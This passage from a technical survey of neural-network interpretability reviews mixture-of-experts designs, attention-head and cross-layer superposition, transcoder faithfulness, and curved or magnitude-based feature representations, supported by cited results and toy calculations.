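Some researchers have redesigned the experts to make them easier to interpret. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) aims to have enough experts that each can hold a single concept. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) had reported a similar pattern in image classifiers, where experts became more specific to one class as their number grew.

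Monet has 262,144 experts per layer, far too many to store separately. In one of its two versions, the layer stores 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves and combines them:

Eᵢⱼ(h) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢh + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Each expert combines one of 512 lower halves with one of 512 upper halves, which gives 512 × 512 possible experts. One router scores the lower halves, another scores the upper halves, and an expert's weight is the product of its two scores. Another version splits each expert lengthwise instead.

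Monet performed slightly but consistently worse than dense models. On average over eight question-answering tests, a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.484, and the two Monet versions with 1.4 billion scored 0.478 and 0.463. At about 4 billion parameters, the dense model scored 0.520, and the Monet versions scored 0.511 and 0.503.

Park and colleagues show individual experts that respond to chemical formulas or to US states, but their main evidence comes from removing groups of experts. In a version trained on code, removing the experts that the routers favoured for Python lowered the success rate by 30.6 percentage points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 on five other languages. Removing the JavaScript experts lowered it by 9.1 points on JavaScript and by an average of 1.4 on the other languages. When they removed the experts for a school subject, accuracy on that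 subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points, on a test where the intact model scored only about ten points above guessing. Each removal took out about 2% of the experts on average, or several thousand per layer. The tests therefore show that groups of experts hold separable knowledge, but they do not show that each expert holds one concept.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, aim for few active neurons inside each expert and don't try to give each expert a concept. Their model, MoE-X, has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 of them on each token. The experts use ReLU, and the router estimates from the weights which experts would have the fewest active neurons on the current token, then picks those.

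They tested it on chess, where answers can be checked against the position on the board. A model learned to predict the characters of game records. "Coverage" measures how well the best single neuron identifies each fact about the board, and "reconstruction" measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
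| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.210, 0.212 | 0.312, 0.283 | 0.528, 0.482 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly equal, and every model ran the same number of parameters per token. SoLU and Monet, both designed for interpretability, scored below the ordinary dense network. Yang and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that Monet scored low because its experts share halves. If the routers pick lower halves 3 and 8 and upper halves 5 and 9, all four combinations run, including any that the input doesn't need. Yang and colleagues scored neurons, while Park and colleagues make their claim about experts.

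Ordinary experts already had most of MoE-X's advantage in coverage. Changing their activation function to ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 and raised reconstruction to 0.829, and the special router added about 0.01. MoE-X also has 16,384 neurons, compared with 4,096 in the dense model, and the researchers' experiments show that coverage rises with width in dense models too. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra neurons, which take more memory but not more computation.

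MoE-X performed better than GPT-2 small on ordinary text, though it used 180 million parameters per token compared with GPT-2's 124 million. Its neurons were about as easy to label as sparse autoencoder features in a test that sampled all ten deciles of activation. This test addresses the objection about strong activations better than the SoLU study did, but it covered the neurons of only one layer and did not include the router.

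### The router's decision

A small experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues shows how a router can carry information that the experts don't need to. Their network had two input features and three experts of one dimension each. In the training run with the lowest loss, one expert handled inputs with only the first feature, another handled those with only the second, and the third handled those with both, so the choice of expert alone indicated which features were present.

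They also prove that experts can in principle avoid superposition completely, as long as no input has more features than an expert has dimensions. The construction uses one expert for every possible combination of features. With 100 features and five per input, it needs 75,287,520 experts, and each feature appears in about 3.8 million of them. Each expert would be easy to interpret, but the layer as a whole would be much harder to describe than a dense one.

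In real models the router is a linear map, so researchers can compute exactly which part of the residual stream it uses. Ye and colleagues split the residual stream h into a visible part, which affects the router's scores, and a blind part, which doesn't. In six models, a classifier reading the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as expected by construction, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. A classifier reading the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75% of the time. The information that determines routing therefore changes from layer to layer, and experts seem to produce what the next router uses from information that the current router doesn't use. The text's language and the token's identity and position were mostly in the blind part.

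This locates the router's input but doesn't explain it. Nobody has shown that the router reads one feature at a time, or tested whether its input is more or less entangled than the activations in a dense network of equal loss.

### Combinations of experts

OLMoE can choose about 4.4 billion different sets of 8 experts in a single layer, so a function could belong to a set of experts but to no single expert in it. Two findings suggest that this matters less than one might expect from the number of possible sets. *MoE Lens* (2026) reports that in DeepSeekMoE, the expert with the largest weight produced nearly the same next-token predictions as all six active experts together, though perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose moderately when the model used only that expert. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) sorted about a million sparse autoencoder features by the experts that dominate them,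 and in every layer more than half had exactly one dominant expert. Most features may therefore be tied to a single expert, but each expert would then have many features, over 4,000 on average in a layer with 128 experts.

Complexity is more likely to be hidden in the sequence of experts that a token passes through across layers. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert for each token in nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, which allows about 35 trillion paths. Tokens that followed the same path tended to have related meanings, even in different languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. In another model, colons followed different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, annotated a type in Python or separated hours from minutes. Ye and colleagues consider the individual experts polysemantic, so labelling them one at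 a time would miss this structure.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An automated judge rated at least 95% of the clusters interpretable whether Ye and colleagues clustered tokens by the visible part, the blind part or the whole vector. The visible part's clusters stood out by grouping different words with a shared function. They had 4.3 distinct tokens in every ten, compared with 1.1 for the blind part. The paths leave out three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b runs for each token. The researchers also observed the paths without changing them, so they haven't shown that a token's path determines what the model does with it. Dense models spread functions over many layers too, and it is unknown whether routing spreads them further.

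### The shared residual stream

Separate experts still write to the same residual stream, so features from different experts can interfere there if their directions overlap. Attention can also combine what different experts wrote at different positions in the text.

The toy experiments can't detect whether routing makes features harder to tell apart between layers, because their output has a separate coordinate for every feature. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that superposition between experts is possible, but they probe only inside the experts. A comparison of the residual streams of an expert model and a dense model at the same loss is still missing. If sparse autoencoders of the same width left more of the expert model's stream unexplained, routing would have separated features inside the layers but made them harder to tell apart between layers.

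## Features spread across layers and attention heads

Expert routing can spread one token's processing over several layers, and ordinary transformers can spread a single feature in a similar way. Later layers read only the total in the residual stream, so several components can build a feature together even if none of them shows it clearly. A constraint that makes each component readable doesn't prevent this.

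### Two heads and two copying rules

Suppose a text mentions Marie Curie, and earlier layers have gathered her full name at the token "Curie". The model should copy the surname after "Dr" and the first name after "Dear". Both rules use information from the same token, and a head's value vector at that token doesn't depend on which word attends to it. A single head that attends to "Curie" from both words therefore copies the same mixture of first name and surname each time.

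Two heads could solve this by implementing one rule each, or each head could implement a mix of both rules. For example, head 1 could put 0.75 of its attention on "Curie" when the current token is "Dr" and 0.25 when it is "Dear". Head 2 could put 0.25 on "Curie" at "Dr" and 0.75 at "Dear". Both heads put the rest of their attention on a token that contributes nothing. For each unit of attention on "Curie", head 1 adds 1.5 to the surname's score and subtracts 0.5 from the first name's, while head 2 subtracts 0.5 from the surname's and adds 1.5 to the first name's.

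| Current word | Score affected | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dr" | Surname | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1 |
| "Dr" | First name | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| "Dear" | Surname | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| "Dear" | First name | −0.125 | 1.125 | 1 |

The sums are correct, but head 1 by itself looks like a surname copier that makes mistakes after "Dear". Deleting head 2 would break the "Dear" case but not the "Dr" case, which would wrongly suggest that head 2 contains only the first-name rule.

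The two rules are only mixed across the two heads, like perpendicular features rotated away from the neuron axes. This is not yet superposition, because two heads have room for two rules. Two heads can't combine three such rules exactly, so some incorrect copying remains unless a later nonlinearity removes it. In attention-head superposition, a layer stores more rules than it has heads, despite these errors.

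### Toy models of attention-head superposition

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes small one-layer attention models trained on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared unusually often. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". The paper focuses on rules that share the same A but need different outputs. When there were more of these rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

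*An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* disputes what this result means. A model can mix rules across heads and still run an exact algorithm, as the two Curie heads do, and the researchers may not have understood it. The post also objects that a one-layer attention model isn't a set of skip-trigrams, so skip-trigrams may be the wrong units to look for.

A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is less open to this objection because the researchers built the correct rules themselves. They generated five heads, each with its own attention pattern and copying weights, and trained a model with two heads to reproduce their combined output. The learned arrangement of the five rules closely resembled those in the toy model of superposition, but generally only when the copying weights were sparse. The model was given the five attention patterns and learned only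 how to mix them, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys.

### Looking for shared features in real heads

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for the same effect in an 18-layer language model. They trained a sparse substitute for an attention layer, in which each feature moves between positions through a learned mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked unrelated words. They say this moderately raised their confidence in attention-head superposition, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

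If five heads all do the same copying job, a feature restricted to one of them misses the other four, even though each head is readable. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes heads that share work in this way. Each head in one set promoted basketball words when a basketball feature was present, and the set did the same for baseball and tennis. This kind of sharing hides little, because examining any one head is enough to see what the group does.

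A year or more of further work hasn't produced a clear example of a feature spread across attention heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that such features exist but have not confirmed one in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. They would also like to find a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads whose strong activity looks easy to interpret, like the features that may be hidden in SoLU's weak activations.

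Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated jobs. It links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", links the pieces of long words, and links each line break to an earlier one. For years, it attends strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a limit the researchers found only by testing one year after another. A head like this can be polysemantic without superposition because it can write years along one direction and line lengths along another. A neuron writes along a single direction, so other neurons have to help distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head's polysemanticity involves superposition.

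Another head was unreadable for a different reason. Its attention pattern couldn't be explained from the words and its own weights alone, because it depended on information copied by an earlier head. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head seems to link places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

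### Attention as pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention scores by splitting the residual stream into sparse autoencoder features at both positions. A head's score, before the softmax, is then a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWuⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key position, uᵢ and uⱼ are the features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Fifty active features at each position give 2,500 pairs, which the researchers rank by size.

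This partly filled a gap in the earlier circuit graphs, which hadn't shown why Haiku chose "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended. The relevant heads attend to the option "1945" because it carries a "correct answer" feature. But the researchers couldn't work out how the model computes that feature, because error nodes obscured its inputs from other words.

Several other things resisted simplification:

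- Many pairs contribute at once. When Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", "Mary" features match "the token after Mary" features, and separate features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The researchers call even this two-part account "a dramatic oversimplification".
- Several heads often carry the same influence. Changing the model's answer in a similar example meant intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention of the rest, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.
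- The formula explains a score, but the softmax compares scores across the whole text. Explaining why a head attended to one word may require explaining why it ignored the others, and the method doesn't find those reasons automatically.

Even after the heads are identified, explaining one attention weight can take a long list of feature pairs. Limiting each head to a few nonzero attention weights would shorten the list of words it attends to, but not necessarily the list of feature pairs behind each weight.

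### Features built by several layers

In cross-layer superposition, several consecutive MLP layers act like one wide layer and build a feature together. Suppose a later layer detects sarcasm when the activation along some direction reaches 1, and four earlier layers each add 0.25 along it. Each layer's contribution comes from neurons that mostly do other things, and their side effects cancel when the contributions are summed. An autoencoder trained on one layer's output could discard the 0.25 as noise.

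A feature spread across layers is hard to tell apart from one that merely persists, because a feature that layer 3 built alone is still in the residual stream at layer 10. Separate autoencoders for each layer would learn the same feature repeatedly.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that learns such a feature once. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers:

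z = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₙ = Dₙz + cₙ

A crosscoder reads the activations xₙ of every layer into one sparse list of features, z, and rebuilds each layer from that list with a separate matrix Dₙ. Shi and colleagues report that, on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, though at large scales it needed about twice as much training computation to match their loss. Many of its features wrote strongly to most layers, in directions that drifted from layer to layer. This is consistent with several layers gradually building a feature together, but also with one early layer forming it and later layers amplifying it.

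Jermyn and colleagues found a similar advantage for attention. One autoencoder for the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. The heads in both layers read the same residual stream, though, so information that persists between those layers could explain some of the reduction.

The cross-layer transcoders behind the circuit graphs use the same idea to replace computation. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training them, approximates the output of MLP layer n as

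m̂ₙ = D₁ₙz₁ + D₂ₙz₂ + … + Dₙₙzₙ + cₙ

Here zₖ lists the features read at layer k, and Dₖₙ determines what they add to the output of layer n. A per-layer transcoder uses only the features read at layer n itself. Shi and colleagues mention a case where cross-layer features replaced a chain of seven repeated features with one at the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter. It loses nothing if the seven steps only amplified one feature, but it is wrong if they computed something new.

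### When a transcoder skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, shows that this second case can happen. A LessWrong post of the same name gives the details.

The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), so it answers "true" when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

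e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1. If d is −1 instead, e is still 1, but f, g, h and i are 0. The second layer can run only after the first, because its only inputs are e, f, g and h.

They then trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four activated on inputs where one of the XORs is false. The transcoder's circuit therefore connects the inputs directly to e,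 f, g, h and i, with no connections from e, f, g and h to i. In the real network, cutting the link between the layers destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept the second step.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why features spread across layers. Activating another feature adds more to the penalty than having an already active feature write to another layer. In TopK versions of the transcoder, the extra writing adds no penalty, because only the number of active features counts. Other versions penalise the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output directions. A feature that writes to two layers with length 1 each then has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features have a total penalty of 2. Across nine layers, the penalty is 3 for one feature and 9 for nine separate features.

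A lookup table also needs many more features as the task grows. With ten XOR pairs, a network of the same design needs 21 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true combination needs 1,024 features. With 23 pairs, the table needs about 8.4 million, close to the 10 million features in the transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible for many real computations.

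Their evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder traced nearly all of the influence on the output to features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the influence accumulated steadily with depth.

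The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer version showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside some memorisation. One group of these features responded to 11 of 20 newly written verb lists and none of 20 controls, and suppressing it changed the completion from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer version had no counterpart to these features and suggested pure memorisation.

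Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the per-layer version could be the one that adds false steps. A commenter who trained transcoders on Qwen 3 tried something close to the researchers' preferred remedy, a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to. This barely changed how active features were distributed across layers, so the geometry of the penalty may be only part of the cause. Even so, the toy network proves that a transcoder can match every output while getting the steps wrong. Output tests are unlikely to reveal the difference in larger models either. In an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder behaved very similarly as replacements.

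### Looking for a procedure with several steps

If a network had learned to search, a transcoder that skips steps could make its choice of move look like a direct response to the input, and the candidate moves look like side effects with no influence on that choice. An analyst would conclude that the network had memorised its answers, even though it could produce sensible and perhaps unwelcome plans for inputs whose answers it could not have memorised.

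The bias mainly removes intermediate steps rather than adding them, so a graph that shows planning, as some circuit-tracing studies report, is less suspect on this account than one that shows none. To check a graph without steps, the researchers recommend cutting the connection between two layers for the feature in question. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, and fail if one layer transforms what the other computed.

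### Constraints that apply to one component at a time

Caps on active neurons, penalties on each MLP layer's activations, and SoLU all act within a layer, so a feature can still be spread across several layers. For example, if each layer may have only ten active neurons, layer 5 can use one neuron for both French and Base64, and layer 6 can use another for Base64 and chess. A later layer can then identify French when the first neuron is active and the second is not. Layers 5 and 6 both satisfy the cap, but neither contains a French feature on its own. Making every weight matrix sparse doesn't prevent such combinations, but it makes them easier to trace because the later layer has few incoming connections.

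Nobody appears to have shown that constraining each layer spreads features across more layers. The closest evidence comes from one-layer models that Anthropic researchers trained to have sparse activations. One neuron responded mainly to three unrelated things, including "it" and the phrase "many of". No other MLP neuron distinguished the three cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the output layer combined the neuron's activation with the rest of the residual stream. The researchers link this to cross-layer superposition, which they consider worse for interpretability than superposition within the MLP layer because the residual stream has no natural axes to inspect. They describe only one neuron and don't compare the model with an ordinary one of equal loss, so the example shows where displaced information could go, but not whether the sparsity pressure moved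 it there.

To block this route, the researchers trained another model in which the MLP output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. Performance dropped severely, and one neuron still responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" in "diplomacy". No other neuron distinguished the two cases, but the model used the strength of this neuron's response to predict the right continuation.

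A direct test would be to train crosscoders of the same size on a constrained network and an ordinary one with equal loss, then compare how many features depend on several layers. Cross-layer transcoders would be a poor choice because they can move features into early layers regardless of what the network does. Methods that split the weights are another option, since their components needn't follow the boundaries between heads. Shi and colleagues describe one by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), which divided about 28 million parameters of a four-layer language model into 38,912 small components. The method doesn't yet fully explain the model, because deleting some combinations of supposedly unimportant components changed the model's output drastically.

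## Features that are not single directions

Crosscoders can follow a feature through several layers, but in each layer they still represent it by one direction. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes make the same assumption, the linear picture, in which an activation vector is a sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength on the current input. Most strengths are zero on any one input. If a feature becomes twice as strong, its contribution doubles in length but keeps its direction.

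The formula describes how a layer stores features, not how later layers read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats these as separate assumptions and concludes that, if features are sparse enough, one layer can hold exponentially many that the next can easily access. The width needed depends on the reading method. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that must work for every combination of k active features needs a width close to k², while a search for the sparsest explanation needs a width of about k, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 active features, that is roughly 10,000 dimensions compared with a few hundred or more.

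### Curves, irreducible features and magnitude codes

A feature manifold is a curve or surface along which a network represents related values, such as temperatures or years. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) write an activation as a sum of points, each on a feature manifold. The linear picture, in which each feature is a single direction, is the special case where every manifold is a ray from the origin.

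A feature that takes up two dimensions may be just two ordinary features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a location splits into two features. Dog breeds are mutually exclusive, so each can have its own direction. Seven points on a circle cannot be split in either way, and the paper calls such a feature irreducibly multi-dimensional. The two coordinates are not independent, because the second must be zero when the first is at its maximum, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

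A magnitude code departs further from the linear picture than a circular feature does. Two pieces of information share a direction, and a reader can separate them only by the size of each contribution. A circular feature stays in a fixed plane and adds to the other features as usual, which is why Engels and colleagues still call their circular features linear in a broader sense.

### Days and months on a circle

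Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility.

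A circle suits calendar arithmetic because the days of the week repeat. If each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, "two days later" is a rotation by about 103 degrees, which a matrix can perform. With the days numbered 0 to 6 along a line, adding two to the last day would give 8, which matches no day.

Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 143 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral answered 31 and 125 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it represents days and months in circles, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

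For the two models that could do the task, the researchers moved the representation of the day to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle also appears to be continuous, since Mistral places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

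Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features. They don't know whether the method missed some, whether most of them have more than two dimensions, or whether few exist.

### Counting characters along a curve

When a text has lines of fixed width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Moving an activation to a different count within those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

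A linear probe also predicts the count, with an R² of 0.985. Someone who ran only this test would probably conclude that the model stores the count as a strength along one direction. A straight line through the curve correlates well with the count, but it misses the bends that keep neighbouring counts apart.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why encoding counts along a straight line would work badly. On a ray from the origin, the vectors for 41 and 42 would differ only in length, which normalisation removes. On a straight line that misses the origin, all the counts together span at most 180 degrees, which leaves an average of about 1.2 degrees between neighbours. A curve through several dimensions can separate the counts better without needing longer vectors.

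The curve also lets an attention head detect when the count approaches the line width. If both were single numbers, the head's score would be their product, which would keep rising past the point where they match. With curves, the head can rotate one onto the other so that the score is highest when the count is slightly below the width.

One such head can't measure the remaining space precisely, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets can together tell such cases apart. Their outputs are each nearly straight but add up to a curve. This is close to the feature shared across heads that Luger and colleagues looked for, although the researchers could describe what each head contributes.

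Near the end of the model, the curved code feeds into a linear one. The remaining space on the line and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the study on open models and reports autoencoder features with similar hill-shaped responses to position. Automatic labels for those features often missed their role in counting.

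### A code in layers of magnitude

The clearest example of a magnitude code comes from a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single vector, its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Each output token went back into the network as the next input.

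The researchers also built a small model by hand to show how the code works. It gives each token one direction and shrinks every later position by a factor of 0.4. After reading A, B, C, its state is

h = 1 × A + 0.4 × B + 0.16 × C

An onion representation stores a sequence as a sum of token vectors, each scaled down by a constant factor from the one before. If the sequence starts with A, B, then A is the largest part, so the model outputs A and subtracts it, which leaves B as the largest. The name comes from the way the model reaches each token by peeling off the previous one. The factor is below one half so that all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. With a factor of 0.4, the sequence B, A, A gives 1 × B + 0.4 × A + 0.16 × A, or 1 × B + 0.56 × A, and no fixed direction in that vector holds "the token in second place".

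To find out which code the trained networks used, the researchers looked for a subspace for each position, or for each pair of adjacent tokens, and replaced its content. They also tested the magnitude code by subtracting one token's vector and adding another's at the scale for that position. An intervention counted as successful if the network then repeated the altered sequence exactly.

| Size of state | Task accuracy | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude code |
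| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The magnitude intervention also works in wide networks that have linear subspaces, so the last column alone is not enough to support the conclusion about small networks, which depends on the linear interventions failing there. A separate test also supports that conclusion. In networks of size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences from the state and a small nonlinear network recovered 4%, while a probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%.

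This code has limited use because it gives access to the tokens only in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that something similar could arise in transformers, but they didn't test any. Normalisation wouldn't prevent it, because dividing the whole state by one number doesn't change the ratio between 1 and 0.4.

### How a sparse dictionary covers a circle

A sparse autoencoder can only use straight directions, so it has to approximate a circle with several of them. Suppose that one unit is active at a time and each unit covers the points within an angle δ of its direction. Each unit then covers an arc of 2δ, so the autoencoder needs π/δ units to cover the full circle of 2π. On a circle of radius 1, the largest squared error is sin²δ.

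| Angle δ | Units needed | Largest squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 6 | 0.25 |
| 10° | 18 | 0.030 |
| 5° | 36 | 0.0076 |
| 1° | 180 | 0.0003 |

Only four units, two for each axis, can also rebuild every point with zero error if two of them may be active at once. But the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the activations, which is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 for a point midway between two axes, compared with 1 for a unit that points straight at it. Averaged over the circle, the four-unit sum is 4/π, or about 1.27. With a penalty weight of 0.1, unlimited extra units can therefore reduce the loss by at most about 0.027 per input, ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes. This reduction is small, but an autoencoder with spare units can keep lowering its loss by using more of them.

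Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether this tiling uses up units that could have represented rarer features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n units is proportional to n^−β. A larger α means rare features are rarer, and a smaller β means adding units to a feature reduces its loss more slowly but for longer. Training gives each new unit to the feature where it reduces the loss most.

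If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of units N. If β is smaller, it grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an autoencoder ten times as wide finds about five times as many features. In a simulation with one common manifold and otherwise ordinary features, an autoencoder with 100 million units found only 3 million features.

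It is unresolved whether real autoencoders behave this way, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. They measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions on which every point had the same length. When the length also varied, the loss stopped improving at about two units per dimension, which is the solution above that uses few units. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius with the intensity of the feature, so varying length may be more realistic. The value of α is even less certain. The exponents of language models' scaling laws suggest 0.07 to 0.34. Michaud and colleagues also infer 0.5 to 0.7 from how often autoencoder units fire, but they seem to have taken the measured slope to be α, when by their formula it is 1 + α.

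They then looked for signs of tiling in autoencoders for Gemma 2. Heavily tiled manifolds should produce many nearly parallel directions, but they found at most about a hundred directions with a close neighbour. In the one autoencoder they inspected, those neighbours never fired.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many units each needed to rebuild known manifolds such as colours, ages and days. Adding units kept improving the reconstructions well beyond the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. Some units responded to one stretch of a curve, and others overlapped with them redundantly. In the manifold for years, some units fired every ten years, on the final digit, while others encoded the decade. So autoencoders don't reach the compact solution as neatly as in the toy experiments. But the study doesn't show that the extra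 units crowd out rarer features, which was the main worry.

Their results may also explain why Engels and colleagues found so few circles. Grouping units by similar direction failed to recover known manifolds in Llama, but grouping them by whether they tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked much better.

Tiling makes it harder to compare a constrained network with an ordinary one. A circle that an autoencoder covers with 18 equally active units counts as 18 effective features in Bereska and colleagues' measure. If a constraint made a network store the same quantity along a line, the count could fall to one or two, and the network would seem much simpler.

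### The case that most features are linear

Researchers have found one-dimensional codes for many kinds of information, including positions on an Othello board, whether a statement is true, longitude and latitude, and people's years of birth and death. By comparison, few circular features have been confirmed. The recurrent networks also used linear subspaces once they were large enough.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tried to measure how much of an autoencoder's error comes from nonlinear combinations of features. A second model predicted the error on OpenLLaMA-3B from the active units, with one part that added them up and another that multiplied pairs of them. It removed 23% of the error, and the additive part accounted for 95.5% of that improvement. This favours the view that features combine linearly, but the other 77% of the error is unexplained and could include codes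 that products of two units can't express. Claflin also suggests that a much larger autoencoder might have learned the additive part by itself.

The evidence for linear features also depends on how researchers search for them. A linear probe that performs poorly doesn't show that information is absent, and one that performs well can miss that the representation is curved, as with Haiku's character count. Researchers therefore can't infer what share of all features is linear from the share among those already found. The broader version of linearity, in which each feature occupies its own small subspace and the contributions add, fits all the transformer examples here but not the recurrent networks.

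### Could a penalty push information into nonlinear codes?

A constraint could favor a magnitude code. For example, suppose a layer has to store two yes-or-no features, A and B, under a limit on how many neurons may be active.

| Features present | Two neurons | One shared neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 and 1 | 0.4 |
| Only A | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 1.4 |

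The shared neuron never uses more than one active neuron, and it lowers the sum of the activations too. If its value is x, two neurons in the next layer can recover both features:

A = (ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 1)) / 0.6

B = (x − A) / 0.4

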